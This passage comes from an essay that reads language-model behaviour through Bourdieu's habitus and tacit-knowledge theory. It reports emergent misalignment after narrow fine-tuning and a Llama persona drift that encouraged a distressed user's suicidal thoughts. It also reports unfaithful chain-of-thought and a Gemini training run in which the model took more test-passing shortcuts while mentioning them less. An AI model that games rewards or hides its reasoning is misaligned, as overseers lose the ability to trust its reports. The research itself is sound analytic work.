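The result $v$ is a persona vector. Researchers can strengthen the trait by adding $v$ to the network's activations while it is answering, or weaken it by subtracting $v$. Anthropic did this for evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making things up). Fine-tuning on wrong answers to school mathematics problems increased all three traits.

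In Anthropic's most telling experiment, adding the bad vectors during fine-tuning made the network's character change less. This happened because the vectors already supplied the bad character that the network would otherwise have learned from the training examples, so fine-tuning changed the weights less. If broad misalignment had nothing to do with these vectors, adding them during fine-tuning shouldn't have protected the network.

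Wang and colleagues looked for the same thing without choosing a trait beforehand. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They narrowed 2.1 million features down to ten that strongly controlled misalignment, and named the strongest "toxic persona". Marks and colleagues point out that this feature is also active on pretraining passages that quote morally questionable characters, so the network was already using it before the fine-tuning.

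Nadaf tested more directly whether the structure exists before harmful fine-tuning, by extracting it from a model that had not undergone any. The model read each answer twice, once after the speaker was described as reckless and once after the same speaker was described as careful. The differences in activations overlapped substantially across four unrelated subjects, including code. Blocking this shared pattern throughout a harmful fine-tune reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers in up to 45.4% of cases.

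The second result is stronger because, in the first, blocking the pattern also stopped the network from learning the narrow task. The absence of broad misalignment there may only mean that the training had failed.

In Bourdieu's terms, pretraining forms a set of schemes for perceiving and producing characters, and training on a narrow task changes which of them the network uses. That would explain why so little training has such wide effects. It also makes the change shallower than any Bourdieu describes. People lose a regional accent slowly, but Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused.

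### Resemblance to the training examples

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the network takes on a new character. They collected 822 prompts from real users and measured how far each lay from the fine-tuning data. For a prompt $s$ with activations $h(s)$, and average activations $\mu$ over the training prompts, the distance was

$$d(s) = 1 - \cos\big(h(s), \mu\big)$$

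The activations came from the network before fine-tuning. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned network's answers were, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations before fine-tuning could be used to predict which questions would get worse answers afterward.

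A gradual decline in transfer with distance fits both habit and habitus. Habit alone can explain why a pigeon that has learned to peck at a yellow light will also peck at an orange one, only less often. But Bourdieu also thought that dispositions carry over through perceived resemblance, and Li and colleagues measured distance in the network's own activations, so two prompts are close if the network represents them as similar.

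The experiments on format are harder to reconcile with habitus. Rewriting the same content in another form, such as turning medical advice into small programs or insecure code into advice about code, cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question, which barely changes its meaning, made the harmfulness of the answers vary widely, with average spreads of between 51.5 and 74.1 points on a 100-point scale. If a person's honesty depended on such additions, we would not think they had much of a character.

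Li and colleagues also doubt that all misaligned networks share one internal pattern. Their model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. This seems to conflict with the common core that Nadaf found, although Nadaf used a different model and extracted the pattern before any fine-tuning.

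In their last argument, Li and colleagues compare fine-tuned networks with networks that were only instructed to be evil. The harmfulness of the instructed networks showed almost no relation to distance, with an average correlation of −0.08, and Li and colleagues infer that fine-tuning does something fundamentally different from a change of persona. But the correlation was −0.66 in one model and +0.69 in another, so distance mattered in some of the instructed networks too, though in opposite directions. The comparison is evidence against a uniformly evil character that appears in every conversation, but not against a bad trait that, like most people's, shows more in some settings than in others.

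### Class taste and the machine habitus

Bourdieu's evidence that dispositions carry over came from taste. In *Distinction*, he argued that a person's preferences in food, music, furniture and sport are related because the same habitus produces them all, and that this habitus reflects the person's position in society. On this account, a skilled observer could make a fair guess at someone's favourite composer from how they set the table.

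Rama and Airoldi (2025), in *The sociocultural roots of artificial conversations*, looked for the same unity in chatbots. In 39 interviews, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Replika to play people in different occupations, including humanities professors, computer scientists, hairdressers and construction workers. The tastes and lifestyles the chatbots described differed by class, and Rama and Airoldi attribute part of this pattern to the design of each product.

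In his book *Machine Habitus*, Massimo Airoldi argues that a machine-learning system undergoes a kind of socialisation, acquiring cultural dispositions from data that people produce under particular social conditions and then acting on those dispositions among other people. Echániz Jiménez (2025), in *Artificial Linguistic Habitus*, applies a similar idea to the way language models use and reproduce socially marked speech. Romele and Rodighiero (2020), in *Digital Habitus or Personalization without Personality*, had already called learning algorithms "habitus machines", but they meant systems that sort users into types and treat each person as an example of a type. The habitus here is one that the machine ascribes to its users and reinforces in them.

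The interviews show that chatbots can portray class taste, but a chatbot может portray a disposition without having it, just as a novelist can describe misers well without being one. A pretraining corpus contains many descriptions of professors and builders, including stereotypes and quite possibly summaries of *Distinction*. A chatbot that gives the professor a taste for string quartets may be drawing on these descriptions, as a well-read student would.

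A more basic objection is that a chatbot seems to have no class habitus of its own, because it can speak like a member of any class. For Bourdieu, a habitus limits what a person can convincingly do. A newly rich man in a salon gives himself away because he can't put on the right manner at will. A chatbot that plays a hairdresser in one conversation and a computer scientist in the next is not limited in this way.

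One reply is that developers train these models to play a particular character by default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded their activations. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default Assistant. Bards, ghosts and tricksters were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other, near the default Assistant. The Assistant's manner also differed between models. Gemma's was calm and systematic, Qwen's was thoughtful and rather like a teacher's, and Llama's was warm and diplomatic.

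A default character with a recognisable manner is a much better candidate for a habitus than the hairdresser is, because it comes from training, appears without instruction, and carries over from one subject to another. However, Lu and colleagues found that training ties a model to this character only loosely. The models stayed in character for coding and practical questions, but tended to drift from it in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own workings. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

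The reply therefore works for ordinary use and is weaker outside it. Bourdieu would expect one habitus to produce different conduct in different fields, so his account allows for a gentler tone with an unhappy user. Losing the character altogether is a problem, because the same dispositions are no longer responding to a new field.

Airoldi's idea may fit better when applied to how a chatbot portrays people. If the chatbot portrays every builder as drinking the same beer and supporting the same football team, no matter who asks or why, this stereotype is a disposition of the network itself, acquired from data and active across many roles. Testing this would require comparing the chatbot's portrayals with how much builders' tastes really vary, using many more than 39 interviews.

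### Familiar wording

Some of the evidence for mere repetition comes from older models. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, predicts that because language models are trained to predict text, they will do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even in tasks where probability should make no difference. One such task is decoding a simple cipher, which only requires replacing each letter according to a rule. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words.

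*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) traces this prediction to a Bayesian analysis, which in the case of the cipher comes down to

$$P(\text{text} \mid \text{cipher}) \propto P(\text{cipher} \mid \text{text})\, P(\text{text})$$

For a perfect decoder, the first factor on the right is 1 for the correct text and 0 for every other, so it doesn't matter how common the text is. Suppose a network decodes a little unreliably, and this factor is only 20 times as large for the correct but strange text as for a smoother wrong one. If the smoother text is 100 times as common in ordinary writing, the network will favour it by 5 to 1. These numbers are again invented, but they show how a network can have a real skill and still produce familiar phrases where they are wrong.

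In 2024 McCoy and colleagues tested o1, a newer OpenAI model than GPT-4 that reasons at length before it answers. It did much better than GPT-4 on rare versions of common tasks, but it still did better with probable text than with improbable text.

Altered riddles test the effect of familiar wording more directly. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 30 pairs of genuine and altered riddles. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and counting the days is enough to explain it. The models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, and 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there.

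Fascendini and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorised the riddles by giving them the first 40% of each one to complete. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is what one would expect of a habit, since practice helps while the situation stays the same but gets in the way once it changes.

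The 100 people who took the same test showed the opposite pattern, scoring 50.5% on the genuine riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle but couldn't exclude riddles the models had memorized. People who had heard the horse riddle many times might well answer "Friday is the horse" to the altered version too.

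None of the nine models used an extended reasoning mode, so the test captured their first response. Even so, they often adjusted to the altered riddles, treating 49.7% of them as trick questions compared with 82.7% of the genuine ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually switched to the plain reading of the altered riddles and scored 91% across both kinds.

Familiar wording can also mislead models when a problem has changed. In the standard Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that has no prize behind it, and the contestant does better to switch to the remaining door. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a variant in which staying is correct, but several models still advised switching.

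Scores on trick questions in general have risen quickly. Epoch AI describes *SimpleBench* as a set of questions that people find fairly easy, some of which contain tricks. SimpleBench reports an average of 83.7% for nine people, 41.7% for OpenAI's o1-preview, and 76.4% for the later Gemini 3 Pro. By June 2026, a list in Doroshenko's newsletter had Claude Fable at 81.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 79.6%. With only nine people in the baseline, 81.9% is about human level. These scores don't isolate the effect of familiar wording, but they make it hard to argue that language models can only match a question to one they have seen before.

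Marks and colleagues treat mistakes on altered riddles as a limitation of the underlying model rather than as part of the Assistant's character. An author who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't write a competent chemist. That is reasonable, but it also means that most evidence of unhumanlike behaviour can't count against their theory. In another of their examples, a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model worked out in its reasoning that this was correct, began its answer with "No", and then corrected itself and apologised. This closely resembles the behaviour of Hopf's official, who starts to rise for the minister and then sits down again.

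### Which behaviours are habits

The reflexive "No" and the famous answer to an altered riddle are habits in Hopf's sense. Both are weaker than his theory requires, since a model can catch the error and some models mostly avoid it. The cipher results fall between habit and general skill, because the network applies a general skill to new messages but habit biases the outcome.

The dispositions that carry over to new situations are mostly those of manner and character. The Assistant's calm or warmth appears in conversations on unrelated subjects, and a network that has learned to give bad advice about cars can invent bad advice about money without being trained to do so. This is what Bourdieu means by "transposable" in his definition of habitus, though changes of format weaken a network's dispositions far more than they would weaken a person's habits of mind.

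A disposition can carry over to a new situation without producing conduct that fits it. When a network trained on 6,000 pieces of bad advice suggests a bank robbery to a user who needs money, the suggestion is consistent with its training but doesn't help the user. Bourdieu explained fit by the match between a habitus and the field that formed it, and this network has had no such field. Gemini 3.1 Pro provides better evidence of fit when it reads the altered riddle and answers that Friday plus three days is Monday. It adjusts to a small change in a very familiar situation, as a good tennis player adjusts to a bad bounce.

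## Whether a network can say how it does what it does

A tennis player who adjusts to a bad bounce usually can't explain how she did it. Pouliot opens his article on practicality with a remark by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi that we know more than we can tell, and practice theorists generally agree. The remark covers three claims, and they needn't all be true of the same skill. The player's know-how may not take the form of a rule. Her account of the stroke may not describe what produced it. And she may play worse if she tries to put the skill into words.

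Psychologists can compare people's explanations with their behaviour, but they can't look inside a head to check whether it contains a rule. Researchers studying networks can also examine the mechanism, although their tools are still crude.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, adds two-digit numbers. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the network, made up of features that often correspond to recognisable concepts, then graphed which features strengthened which others as the model worked out an answer.

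For 36 + 59, the graph contains two parallel paths. One adds something near 36 to something near 60 and produces a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Haiku combines the two results and answers 95.

The two paths are enough because numbers with the same last digit lie ten apart. If $r$ is the rough estimate of $a + b$ and

$$|r - (a+b)| < 5,$$

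then only one number less than 5 away from $r$ has the right last digit, and that number is the sum. Here $r$ is 92, and the only number between 87 and 97 that ends in 5 is 95. The schoolbook method has to carry a 1 from the ones to the tens. Haiku's method doesn't, because the rough path already works with the whole numbers.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer it had given in that conversation and found the two parallel paths again. So Haiku described a correct way of adding, but as far as they could tell, it had not used it.

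The mismatch is less surprising given how training works. For a piece of text that contains a problem $s$, an answer $a$ and an explanation $e$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi(e \mid s, a)$$

The first term falls when the network gets better at predicting the answer, and the second falls when it gets better at predicting how people explain such answers in writing. Neither term compares the explanation with the computation inside the network. People who explain addition nearly always mention carrying, so a network trained on their text will too. Lindsey and colleagues explain this in much the same way.

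Haiku's answer gives the official method of arithmetic, much as people in Algeria gave Bourdieu the official marriage rule. He thought that an outsider's questions lead people to talk about rules, and that their answers hide how they actually manage their affairs, even from themselves.

One sum in one small model is weak evidence, and the method has limits. Lindsey and colleagues say that it gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, that they selected successes for publication, and that the substitute only approximates the real network. The part it misses could therefore include a carrying step. But they also checked the last-digit path in the original network. The feature for "6 plus 9" is active in many texts that aren't arithmetic exercises, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959 gives the publication year, 1995.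 When they replaced that feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

Other networks don't add the way schools teach it either. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes how Meta's Llama 3.1 8B represents a number by its position on several circles, each giving the remainder after division by a different number. The number 17 is at 1 on the circle for 2, 2 on the circle for 5, 7 on the circle for 10 and 17 on the circle for 100. To add 6 and 8, the network adds separately on each circle. It gets 0 on the circle for 2 and 4 on the circles for 5 and 10, which are the remainders for 14. It uses the same method to work out that six months after August is February, turning August into 8 and 14 back into a month. Goodfire changed the month in the answer by moving the positions on the circles, but this took far stronger activity than the network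 normally produces. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a kind of helix and add by manipulating it.

### Mechanisms that can be put into words

None of these networks seems to use the rule that children learn at school, but they do contain something like rules. "Add the remainders separately" is a rule, and "6 plus 9 ends in 5" is an entry in a table that most pupils memorise. The networks have no statement of the rule that they look up and apply. The regularity consists in how the features act on one another, which is roughly what Ryle thought about a boy who plays chess correctly without reciting the rules.

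Sometimes the mechanism does follow steps that anyone could state. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku activates features for Texas and then for Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". Haiku also associated Dallas with Austin more directly, so its answer came partly from an inference and partly from something like a habit. It did all of this before writing a word, which is a problem for Pouliot, who tends to treat unreflective know-how as know-how without representations.

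A medical example counts against the claim about explanations. Lindsey and colleagues described a woman thirty weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked Haiku which other symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances. The features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active, although the word didn't appear in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku suggested asking about appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem. Haiku's written explanation also named preeclampsia, so in this case the stated reason was among the real causes.

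Bourdieu's doctor uses a system of classification that he has never formulated, and here researchers could read part of such a system off the network. But Haiku may just be repeating the standard explanation, as it does with addition. In this case, its mechanism happens to resemble the one described in medical textbooks. For another patient, who had signs of heart trouble, Haiku listed reasons for asking about chest pain, but Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell from the graph whether it had compared one diagnosis with another.

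### What written reasoning leaves out

An explanation given after an answer has no influence on it. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and one would expect this text to be more informative, since the answer can depend on it.

Researchers test this by adding something that influences a model's answer and checking whether its reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models a series of multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer always came first. According to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models then preferred the first option on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test in which researchers put hints about the answer into the questions. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer,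 Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old by now, but the experiment shows that a long and plausible chain of reasoning can omit what determined the answer.

People do this too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported on shoppers who had compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right most often, by a wide margin. None of them mentioned its position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

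These findings support the claim that explanations often fail to report causes, but they don't tie the failure to know-how, since neither picking the right-hand stockings nor picking option A is a skill. The explanations also failed in a different way from the one practice theorists usually describe. Pouliot's diplomats fall back on "common sense" and "tact" because they have no better account to give, whereas Haiku and the shoppers gave complete, confident accounts that were wrong. Someone who interviews a skilled agent should probably worry more about fluent but wrong explanations than about missing ones.

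### The penalty on Gemini's reasoning

A model can also omit something because training discouraged it from mentioning it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces Google's safety work on that model, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an accidental experiment on this. In a small training run that didn't feed into any product, a penalty meant for shortcuts (solutions that earn the score without doing the task, like the coding agent's edited test) also applied to the model's written reasoning.

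Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. During training, words related to such shortcuts became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions, but it is less clear that it caused the rise in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway as the model got better at finding them.

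The policy-gradient formula suggests how this can happen. If the model writes reasoning $r$ and then takes action $a$, a reward $R$ changes the weights in the direction

$$R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r \mid s) + R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s, r)$$

When a grader penalises a shortcut because the reasoning admits to it, training discourages what the model did. But a run that takes the same shortcut without admitting it may avoid the penalty and still receive the reward for passing. Training then strengthens both the shortcut and the tendency not to mention it.

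The model mentioned nearly nine in ten of its shortcuts at the start of the run, so its later failure to mention them doesn't mean its know-how is tacit. Peter Jackson's French diplomats could also have used the word "force" but kept it out of their letters, so its absence isn't evidence of tacit know-how either.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without written reasoning, so written reasoning may also become a less important source.

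### Networks that describe their own dispositions

So far the evidence favours the practice theorists, at least on explanations. The best evidence against them comes from Jan Betley and colleagues. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), they trained models on examples of a behaviour without naming it, then asked the models about themselves. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) recounts that models that had learned to make risky choices could describe this tendency. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a model trained on insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure." Reber's students, by contrast, could say very little about the grammar they had learned.

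One explanation doesn't require the network to examine itself at all. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, produced the same ability with the smallest possible LoRA add-on. They could reproduce nearly all of its effect by adding one fixed vector to the network's activations:

$$h' = h + v$$

If $v$ pushes the network towards risk in whatever it writes, it will choose the gamble and also use words like "bold" when asked about its character. A gloomy man asked what he is like gives a gloomy answer, which is correct even if he hasn't looked inward. This would fit Bourdieu's theory, because he thought that one set of dispositions produces both what people do and how they judge things, including themselves. Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the self-description worked only within the trained domain and had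 a separate representation for each task, which counts against a general faculty of self-knowledge.

It is harder to explain away the experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025). They trained two models to choose between things like flats or holidays according to arbitrary preferences, for example a strong preference for natural light and a weak one for quiet. Each option has attributes $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and the model should pick the option with the highest

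$$U = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

The models saw only choices, never the weights $w_i$. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews the results. The weights that best explained the models' new choices correlated with the target weights at 0.84 and 0.87 for the two models. The models' own estimates of how much each attribute mattered to them correlated with their actual weights at 0.54 and 0.50. A general push towards "risk" couldn't produce such specific numbers. After some training on accurate self-reports, the correlations rose to about 0.75, even for kinds of choices that hadn't appeared in that training. Reports about preferences the models had from the start also improved, from 0.46 to 0.71 in one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the other.

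A correlation of 0.54 still leaves about 70% of the variation in the weights unexplained. The reports are also about stable preferences, not the computation behind any single answer, as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge. Someone choosing a flat may know that he cares more about light than quiet without knowing how his brain compares two flats.

Philosophers would also ask whether the network knows these things in a way that an outsider can't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates this idea, called privileged access, with hunger. You can feel your own hunger, while other people have to infer it from your face or what you say. Felix Binder and colleagues tested for privileged access by training one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's. The first model predicted its behaviour better than the second did, although both learned from examples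 of the same behaviour.

That is good evidence of an advantage, but the model may get it by trying out the question internally. An English speaker can find out whether "red big bus" sounds wrong by saying it under his breath. He has better access to his own sense of grammar than a foreigner observing him, but still can't state the rule.

Other studies find no advantage. Siyuan Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models. In another case, a model had seemed able to report its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, but its reports followed the style of the text it had just written, which any reader could have used.

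*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) is the most sceptical study. A model's description of itself fitted other models about as well as it fitted that model, and removing the models' tendency to hold things back didn't make the descriptions accurate. Models predicted their own responses poorly even when they were shown the exact test item. Their self-assessments carried some information, but it was distorted differently from model to model, which suggests that part of the problem is putting the information into words. The study didn't rule out that models behave differently when they recognise a test.

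The positive and negative findings may conflict less than they appear to. Betley's and Plunkett's teams mostly asked about a strong, narrow disposition that training had just added, while *Strangers to Themselves* concerns a model's ordinary character, for which a stock description of a helpful assistant is always available. It seems that networks can partly report what they are disposed to do, but there is much less evidence that they can report how they do it.

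A better test would examine the network's internal computation. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes checking whether a network's decision and its report about the decision share computational structure. In Haiku, one could suppress the path that computes the rough sum and see whether the explanation changes along with the answer. If the explanation still described carrying the 1, it would not depend on that path.

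### When spelling it out does harm

The idea that words can spoil a skill has some support in psychology. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery and asked half of them to write a description of the robber's face. Later, 38% of those who wrote a description identified the robber, compared with 64% of the others. A large replication in 2014 found the same effect, but smaller.

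*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), by Ryan Liu and colleagues, tested language models on six tasks that people tend to do worse when they reason first. On Reber's artificial-grammar task, OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before it answers, scored 36.3 percentage points lower than GPT-4o did when it answered directly. These are different models, but GPT-4o also did worse when it had to reason first. Reasoning also made models less accurate at recognising faces and slower to learn categories with exceptions. On the other three tasks, it didn't consistently hurt performance and sometimes helped.

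One can see why by writing out the probability of a correct answer when the network first produces some reasoning $r$:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid s) = \sum_r \pi(r \mid s)\, P(\text{correct} \mid s, r)$$

Suppose a network gets 80% of the strings right when it answers directly. If it first writes down the true grammar, it gets 95%, and if it writes down a wrong one, it gets 60%. With a 30% chance of finding the true grammar, its expected score is 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 60 = 70.5%, which is lower than if it had answered directly. In this invented example, putting the skill into words does harm only when the network states it badly and then relies on that statement instead of the skill.

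Later work supports this. In *The Curse of CoT* (2025), Tianshi Zheng and colleagues compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning in sixteen models, on nine sets of tasks where the model has to infer a pattern from a few examples. Direct answers were generally better. They attribute this to the models' weak explicit guesses at the pattern and to the reasoning text itself, which puts more distance between the examples and the answer. The models in both papers are at least a year old, and a newer model that finds the true pattern more often should lose less from step-by-step reasoning, or even gain from it.

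In mathematics, writing out the steps usually helps a network a great deal. A network can do only a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, but it can write down an intermediate result and use it later. So the claim that words spoil performance applies to some skills, mostly those where examples teach more than anyone can easily state, but does not hold for many others.

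Gift exchange is a different case. A household that announced its reasons for waiting a month would ruin the gift because of how the neighbours would take the announcement, but the household's sense of timing could remain intact.

### Know-how without a body

Someone sympathetic to Bourdieu might object that all these experiments test the wrong sort of thing, because he places the deepest know-how in the body, and a language model has no body. He remarks that parents can teach a whole view of the world through orders as trivial as "stand up straight" or "don't hold your knife in your left hand". A Kabyle man of honour shows what he is by his steady walk and by how he looks at other men. People can't inspect what they learn in this way as they would a piece of information, because it has become part of how they stand and move.

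The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a related argument about computers, beginning with *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He mainly criticised AI built on explicit rules. He and his brother Stuart described how a beginner follows rules, while an expert sees what the situation requires and responds. Dreyfus recognised that trained networks largely escape this criticism. But in the 1992 edition he argued that a network would still have to generalise from its examples as people do, and that people find the same things similar and relevant because they share needs, a culture and a body of a certain shape.

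This version of the argument can be tested, and the results are mixed. Language models pick out what is relevant in an ordinary question far better than one would expect from Dreyfus. But they also generalise in ways that no person would. In Li and colleagues' experiments, for example, random tokens changed how harmful a misaligned model's answers were. Dreyfus could fairly cite this in his favour, but it doesn't show that the lack of a body is the cause, since the network also differs from a person in its structure and in how it learned.

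Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, thinks Dreyfus puts too much weight on the body. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he sorts tacit knowledge by the reason people don't state it.

| Kind of tacit knowledge | Why people don't state it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | They could, but they keep it secret, or don't realise that others need it | Details that laboratories left out of their papers on how to build a laser |
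| Somatic | Human bodies and brains can't use the statement, even if someone writes it down | Balancing on a bicycle |
| Collective | It belongs to a society and changes with it, so one learns it by taking part | Riding a bicycle in city traffic |

Collins came to the first kind through fieldwork in the early 1970s, when he found that no laboratory had built a certain type of laser from published descriptions alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. A language model trained only on papers would presumably have been stuck as well. A model trained more broadly can do better where someone has mentioned the missing detail in a forum post or a manual, because its training data includes far more of these than any laboratory could read. It has no access to what nobody wrote down, unless it can try things out, as a coding agent does when it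 runs a program and reads the error.

Balancing on a bicycle best fits the objection about the body, but Collins doesn't think the skill is beyond machines. Polanyi had worked out the rule that cyclists follow, which relates how sharply they turn the handlebars to their speed and angle of lean. People can't apply the rule quickly enough for it to help them ride, but a machine with the right sensors and motors could. A language model can explain the rule but can't ride, because it has no such sensors or motors.

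Collins argues that machines lack collective tacit knowledge. A cyclist, for example, has to know when it is acceptable to squeeze past a bus in traffic, and that differs between Amsterdam and Rome. Collins thinks people acquire such knowledge only by living in a society, mainly by talking with its members, and that machines don't do this.

Because Collins thinks talking is so important, he requires much less of the body than Dreyfus does. His example is Madeleine, a patient described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind, had never used her hands and had learned about the world largely from people who read to her, yet she spoke fluently about it. Dreyfus replied that Madeleine still had a body, with a front and a back, that felt things and that other people moved around. A language model has no such body, so her case is only a partial precedent.

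Collins tested his own view by spending years among gravitational-wave physicists, though he never did the physics himself. In 2006 he answered a set of questions about their field, and nine researchers compared his answers with those of a real gravitational-wave physicist without knowing who had written which. Seven couldn't tell, and two thought Collins was the physicist. If a sociologist can learn to answer that well through talk alone, it is less surprising that a network can learn a lot from text alone.

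Language models have shown much of what Collins counts as collective knowledge. Speaking a language well is one of his standard examples, since no rulebook covers what counts as a joke or a tactful refusal. Current models handle both well most of the time. Models can also take part in some practices because those practices consist largely of text. A coding agent writes programs that run, whereas Collins could talk like a physicist but couldn't contribute to the physics.

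Castelle (2026) argues in *Is Language Social Action?* that sociologists may have underestimated this because they paid too little attention to language. In older computer simulations of societies, agents traded, cooperated or moved house, but never spoke. In a newer one, Smallville, a language model plays all the inhabitants of a small town. All their actions start as text, which the model writes one token at a time, choosing each from about 100,000. Castelle thinks such simulations give some support to the view of many linguistic anthropologists that using language is itself a way of acting socially. If so, a system without a body can take part in more of social life than Bourdieu's examples suggest, though still not in the part that depends on how people walk.

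Castelle also lists two obvious mismatches between language models and human actors. The models have no bodies, and they can't update their weights with every interaction. The second is more serious for Collins's argument, because a person who moves to Rome gradually learns how people cycle there, while a network with fixed weights starts every conversation from what it learned in training. The inhabitants of Smallville, for example, tend to talk too formally, which its designers suspect comes from how the underlying model was trained, and talking with their neighbours won't change this.

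## When dispositions no longer fit the situation

A cyclist who moves from Amsterdam to Rome will probably ride as she did at home for the first few weeks, until she learns how people ride there. She still signals, holds her line and judges gaps as well as ever, but the drivers don't respond as Dutch drivers do. Bourdieu called this lag hysteresis, a term from physics that describes, for example, how iron can stay magnetic after the magnet is gone.

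The idea predicts that when conditions change faster than dispositions can, people will keep acting in their old ways, and do so competently, even where those ways no longer work. Someone who calculated what to do would change course on learning that conditions had changed, and someone without the skill would act clumsily.

### Peasants with wages, farmers at a dance

In *Algeria 1960*, Bourdieu describes peasants who had grown up with barter and mutual aid and now had to deal with the wages, credit and written contracts of a colonial economy. A Kabyle household kept its grain in large earthenware jars with holes at different heights. When the grain sank below the middle hole, the mistress of the house knew it was time to economise. A month's wages had no such mark. Early in the twentieth century it was not unusual for farm workers to spend a month's pay in a few days, and nomad shepherds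 later did much the same when their employers began paying them in cash.

Poverty could explain some of this even if dispositions did not lag behind circumstances. A worker whose wage barely covers his food will spend it quickly however good he is with money. Bourdieu also reports that peasants turned down free terraces for planting trees, and took a slight interest only after seeing the results on the colonists' land. He attributes this to their distrust of an abstract, calculated future, but someone who calculated carefully and was too poor to risk a failed experiment would also have let others try it first.

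Better evidence is that people adapted at different speeds. According to Bourdieu, this depended on their type of work and especially on how long and how intensively they had already dealt with the cash economy. We would expect this if economic dispositions come from training, but people with more contact with cash presumably also had more of it, which might explain some of the difference. *A formação do habitus económico* (Bourdieu, 2004) describes Algeria during its war of independence as almost a laboratory for studying the mismatch, but much besides the economy was changing during the war.

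Bourdieu thinks the peasants could adapt only by reinventing their old ways, and he gives grain loans as an example. Wheat cost twice as much in spring as at harvest, so in some places a man who borrowed grain in spring had to return double the amount. He still repaid the loan in grain, but the amount now followed the market price.

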